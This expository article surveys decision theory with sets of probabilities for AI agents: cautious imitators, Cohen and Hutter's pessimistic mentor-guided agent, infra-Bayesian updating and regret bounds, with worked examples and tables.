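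The proposed remedy applies worst-case reasoning to the imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking the person for help. Suppose one model gives two acts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1 and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person.

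The drawback is that an agent held close to this imitator will sometimes refuse to act. Its designers need someone available to answer requests for help, although the imitator makes these rarely as time goes on. Nobody yet knows how to compute the ideal version efficiently. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on a small collection of trained models where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might omit the model that describes the person correctly.

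## Agents that learn with sets of possible environments

An agent that keeps a set of models must revise the set as evidence comes in. An agent with a single distribution conditions on the evidence by dropping the states it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Neither maximum entropy nor the maximin rule is easy to reconcile with conditioning.

### Maximum entropy against conditioning

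Suppose a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1 and the agent knows nothing else. Maximum Shannon entropy gives each value a probability of 1/3. The agent will soon learn the mean, which it expects to be either −0.4 or 0.4. In either case, maximum entropy will lower the probability of 0 from 0.333 to 0.292, so the agent knows about the change in advance. This cannot happen to a Bayesian who conditions, whose present probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A trader could sell the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the value is 0, at a price of 0.333, and buy it back for 0.292 after the agent learns the mean.

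Any mean other than 0 lowers the probability of 0 in this way, so the agent avoids the conflict with Bayesian updating only if it is certain beforehand that the mean is 0. Grünwald and Dawid cite Seidenfeld and Uffink for this conflict. How severe the conflict is depends on the loss function. Under the Brier score, the probability of 0 stays at 1/3 for every mean between −2/3 and 2/3 and falls only outside that range.

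Defenders of maximum entropy can reply that the announcement is not one of the three outcomes, so the agent has nothing to condition on. To condition, it would need a prior over possible announcements, much as van Enk used a prior over the die's true chances. An agent can also prepare for the maximum entropy distribution without believing it. A maximin agent that knows the mean is 0.4 would not sell the ticket for 0.292, because the probability of 0 could be anything up to 0.6. But new information causes a different problem for this agent.

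### A good bet that the agent refuses after any news

Suppose someone independently tosses a fair coin Y and a coin X that lands heads with an unknown probability x, anywhere from 0 to 1. A bet pays 2 if Y lands heads and costs 1 if it lands tails, so its expected gain is 0.5 and a maximin agent accepts it.

Now suppose that the agent first learns whether the two coins match, and nothing else. If they match, the probability that Y is heads becomes

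0.5x / [0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)] = x.

This probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so the lowest expected gain is −1 and the agent refuses. If the coins differ, the probability becomes 1 − x, and the agent refuses again. Statisticians call this widening of the probability range "dilation". The agent knows in advance that it will refuse after either answer, so it would pay up to 0.5 not to hear it. The agent avoids free information here, as in the earlier pair of coin bets.

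Each refusal makes some sense by itself, because once the agent knows that the coins match, a bet on Y is also a bet on X, and it knows nothing about X. The agent refuses after both answers only if the range for x extends both below 1/3 and above 2/3. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, it would still expect to gain at least 0.2 after either answer.

One remedy is to choose a complete plan before hearing the answer.

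| Plan | Expected gain | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accept only if the coins match | 1.5x − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only if the coins differ | 1 − 1.5x | −0.5 |
| Never accept | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to accept whatever the news is, but once the news arrives, the agent must abandon this plan to follow its own rule.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains such reversals with two games against a bookmaker who picks the distribution. The bookmaker picks before the agent receives its information in the first game, and afterwards in the second. An agent that plans ahead is playing the first game, while an agent that conditions every distribution and then applies minimax is playing the second. The bias of X does not depend on the answer, so the first game fits this example better. Grünwald and Halpern work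 out when the best plan is to condition on the information and when it is to ignore it, as with the two coins.

Making the set rectangular also removes the inconsistency, but the agent loses its knowledge that Y is fair. The enlarged set would contain distributions in which Y lands tails whatever the answer is, so the agent would refuse the bet from the start. Rectangularity is not always necessary for consistency. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, the agent sees a fair coin toss before choosing an act whose loss depends on an unknown bit, and the agent learns nothing about the bit from the toss. The set is not rectangular, yet the act that is minimax after the toss is also part of a minimax plan made before it.

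### An agent that acts on the worst of its likely models

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses ordinary Bayesian updating to choose its set of world-models. It starts with a prior over a countable class of models and conditions on everything it observes. At each step, it adds models to the set from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models.

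Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

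Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at most

(1 − β) / w(E),

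where w(E) is the prior probability of a certain pessimistic model. That model agrees with the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

As in the earlier argument about imitators, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one until E happens. Such models were a danger for an imitator, but here they make the agent safer. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the set and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor. Its designers do not need to be able to describe E or even recognize it.

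But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w(E) is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, so that the true model becomes probable. This also raises w(E), but the ratio between the probabilities of the pessimistic and true models never changes. If the pessimistic model is a thousand times less probable than the true one, 1 − β must still be at most about one in 100,000.

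The threshold β determines which models the agent considers, but the agent then ignores how probable each of them is. In the three-plan example, suppose the agent treats "right" and "wrong" as two world-models with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If β is below 0.9, the agent considers only "right" and takes the bold plan, however much that plan would lose if the model were wrong. If β is 0.9 or higher, the agent considers both equally and takes the cautious plan, so no value of β leads it to take the middle plan.

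β also doesn't control how closely the agent resembles its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, while heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. At every value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin would eventually be 99% sure that they don't, which would probably never happen if the mentor always chose. If β is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The theorem limits which actions the agent takes at the last step before an unprecedented event, but the agent can still bring the world close to one. The theorem also applies to good events, so a very pessimistic agent will probably leave many beneficial innovations to the mentor.

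The theorem assumes that the agent's class of models includes both the true environment and the pessimistic model for E. A class of all computable models would satisfy this, but nobody could run the resulting agent. The performance results are also only asymptotic. Cohen and Hutter explain that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because a single mistake may be irreversible.

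### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An agent smaller than its world may not have the true environment among its models. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may not belong to it, and if Alice uses one that doesn't, Bob's assumption about her is false.

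Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing an alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, in which Appel writes as Diffractor, presents it as a solution to this problem. Each hypothesis in this framework is a set of environments, so it can describe one regularity and leave everything else unspecified. A note later added to the introduction recommends that newcomers read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb.

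For example, suppose an agent guesses bits one at a time and earns 1 for each correct guess. Every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model, and so far they have all been 0. A Bayesian agent starts with two equally probable models:

- Even-numbered bits are always 1, and odd-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.9.
- Every bit is 1 with probability 0.4.

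The first model gives each observed pair of bits a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the second gives it 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After ten pairs, the odds in favour of the second model are more than 6,000 to 1. The Bayesian now guesses 0 every time, so it gets every even-numbered bit wrong, even though all of those bits have been 1.

An infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis that even-numbered bits are 1 and odd-numbered bits can be anything, so no odd-numbered bit can count against it. The agent's best plan is to guess 1 on the even-numbered bits and toss a fair coin for the others. It earns at least 0.75 per bit on average if the bits do not depend on its tosses.

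The Bayesian would succeed here if it also had a third model, in which even-numbered bits are always 1 and odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses. This is the maximum entropy distribution in the infra-Bayesian's set, and it gives the same probability to all sequences of the same length that the set allows. With other losses, however, replacing each set with its entropy maximizer and then updating by Bayes' rule can fail, because the distribution that an agent should prepare for can be a poor one to learn with. Suppose that wrongly guessing 1 on an odd-numbered bit incurs nine times the loss of wrongly guessing 0. The generalized entropy of that bit is then greatest when its probability of being 1 is 0.9. This distribution is the first of the Bayesian's two models, which lost to the second.

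An act's guaranteed value under a hypothesis is its lowest expected reward over the environments in the set. The hypothesis's maximin value is the highest guaranteed value of any act, which is 0.75 per bit in this example. If the agent also has a prior over hypotheses, it averages each act's guaranteed values using the prior's weights, so it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis.

### Keeping track of what might have happened

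To update consistently, infra-Bayesian agents keep more than a set of distributions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement the framework for simple problems. Each member of their set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it evaluates a reward function f as

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

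When the agent makes an observation, it removes the ruled-out possibilities from μ without rescaling the rest to add up to 1. It then adds the expected reward from the removed possibilities to b. Finally, it rescales the whole set at once, which does not change how it ranks its acts.

This update solves the problem with the two coins. Suppose the agent had planned to accept the bet after either answer, and it learns that the coins match. The removed possibilities are those in which they differ, and their contribution to the expected gain was 1 − 1.5x. This becomes the offset. Accepting the bet now is worth

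(1.5x − 0.5) + (1 − 1.5x) = 0.5

for every x. Refusing is worth 0 + (1 − 1.5x), which can be as low as −0.5. The agent therefore accepts, as it had planned. A low x makes the bet bad if the coins match, but it would have made the bet good if they had differed, and the offset preserves this connection. With only one distribution in the set, the offset is the same for every act, and the rule reduces to Bayesian updating.

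The agent now has no reason to avoid the news, but its choice depends on what it would have gained in a case that it knows did not occur. Kosoy and Appel welcome this kind of behaviour in their introduction and relate it to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before its observations. Anyone who thinks an agent should consider only cases that could still be true will see it as a drawback.

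### How fast such agents can learn

An agent that starts with many hypotheses has to find out which are true. In this literature, regret is the number of rounds T times the maximin value of the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. Unlike Savage's regret, it compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what Nature will choose within it.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first of these bounds. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks an act and observes an outcome. Nature chooses the distribution of the outcome from a set that depends on the act, and this choice may depend on the whole history. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown, while the split between the two depends on the weather,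 the films showing and the lights themselves. If the crossings on the two roads have the same timings, the total waiting time does not depend on the split, so this setting equalizes the loss over everything the hypothesis leaves open.

The bounds require each hypothesis to restrict the average outcome of an act to a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as the fixed total of trips does. The restriction must also not merely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a tiny error in such a restriction can greatly change what Nature can do. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) later improved the bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear, and extended the theory to Markov decision processes in which Nature picks each transition from a set. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

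| Source | Setting | Regret | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear restrictions | √T | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear restrictions, finitely many acts and outcomes | √T | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | None known |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear restrictions, with acts and outcomes in balls | √T | Yes |

A regret of √T means that with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is ten times smaller. No learner can improve on this rate in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it. Kosoy also proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of T in some easier cases, such as when the optimal act's worst case is better than every suboptimal act's best case by a fixed margin. The bound for Markov decision processes can be weak in practice. With 10 states, 4 actions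 and episodes of 10 steps, the bound on average regret falls below 0.1 per episode only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Kosoy and Pathak's learner is the first of these to run in polynomial time. It keeps a region containing the combinations of acts and average outcomes that it has learned Nature can produce. For each act, it calculates the worst reward, penalizing outcomes outside the region instead of excluding them, and plays the act with the highest result. It repeats that act until the average outcome lies clearly outside the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. Enlargements are rare because each one greatly increases the region's volume. Between enlargements, the act earns about as much as the learner calculated. The learner doesn't need to learn about outcomes that Nature could produce but doesn't. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a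 regret of T to the power 2/3, and GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, even finding the best act for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. This restriction is serious because the distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best act is easy but learning is still hard.

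*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a related result for prediction without rewards. The learner may name several labels, and it is correct if the actual label is among them and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. In the example with bits, it should name only 1 for the even-numbered bits and both 0 and 1 for the odd-numbered ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

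These learners are pessimistic about what Nature will do within a hypothesis, but their optimism about which hypothesis is true leads them to explore. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, is pessimistic about which model is true and relies on a mentor to explore. Optimism is safe only if mistakes are not permanent. The bandit problems offer the same acts in every round, and the Markov decision processes restart after each episode, so the regret bounds do not cover environments in which one act can cause irreversible harm.

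### The worst case and what an agent cannot learn

A critic of the introductory posts asked why anyone should choose policies by their worst case, when nobody plans for the possibility of having a stroke within seconds. The critic expected the reply that an agent in a complex world has no average case to use instead. The critic argued that if the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the agent has considered, the agent does not know the worst case either.

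The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot learn, so it does not plan for the worst conceivable case. For example, one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true. The reply also compared infra-Bayesianism with an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis and favours short programs. Such a Bayesian is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside a simple world of the kind it expects. A limited version could exist there, but it would have to assume that the whole world is simple and easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some properties of the world to be simple and easy to compute.

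In the three-plan example, a prior over sets can change which plan the agent takes. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that p is at most 0.15, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that p could be anything. In the worst case, the average value of p is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.235. The expected losses are then 4 for the cautious plan, 2.7 for the middle plan and 4.7 for the bold plan, so the agent takes the middle plan. If it merged the two hypotheses into one set without weights, it would take the cautious plan.

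Learning reduces the pessimism further. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the agent guessing bits also considers the hypothesis that even-numbered bits are 1 and odd-numbered bits are 0. If the bits keep following this pattern, the agent must earn nearly 1 per bit, instead of 0.75, to have low regret.

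The critic's second point still partly holds, because these guarantees require at least one hypothesis to be true. The agent can always include the hypothesis that anything may happen, but that hypothesis guarantees no more than Wald's rule does. Someone still has to supply a useful partial description, although one is easier to find than a complete model.

The designer must also decide which uncertainties get weights. Aryal and colleagues tested this with two acts, the first of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first act also sometimes loses 1,000. They compared an infra-Bayesian agent that had no weights for safe and risky worlds with Bayesian agents that always took the act with the highest expected reward.

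| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the √T bounds do not apply to it.

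In another test, the reward probability could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first act and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second act, and would have done so even if the first had given more reward in every round so far. Its only hypothesis allowed the probabilities to change at any time, so past rewards gave it no information about the next round. If it had also considered the hypothesis that each act's probability is fixed, it could have learned to take the first act.
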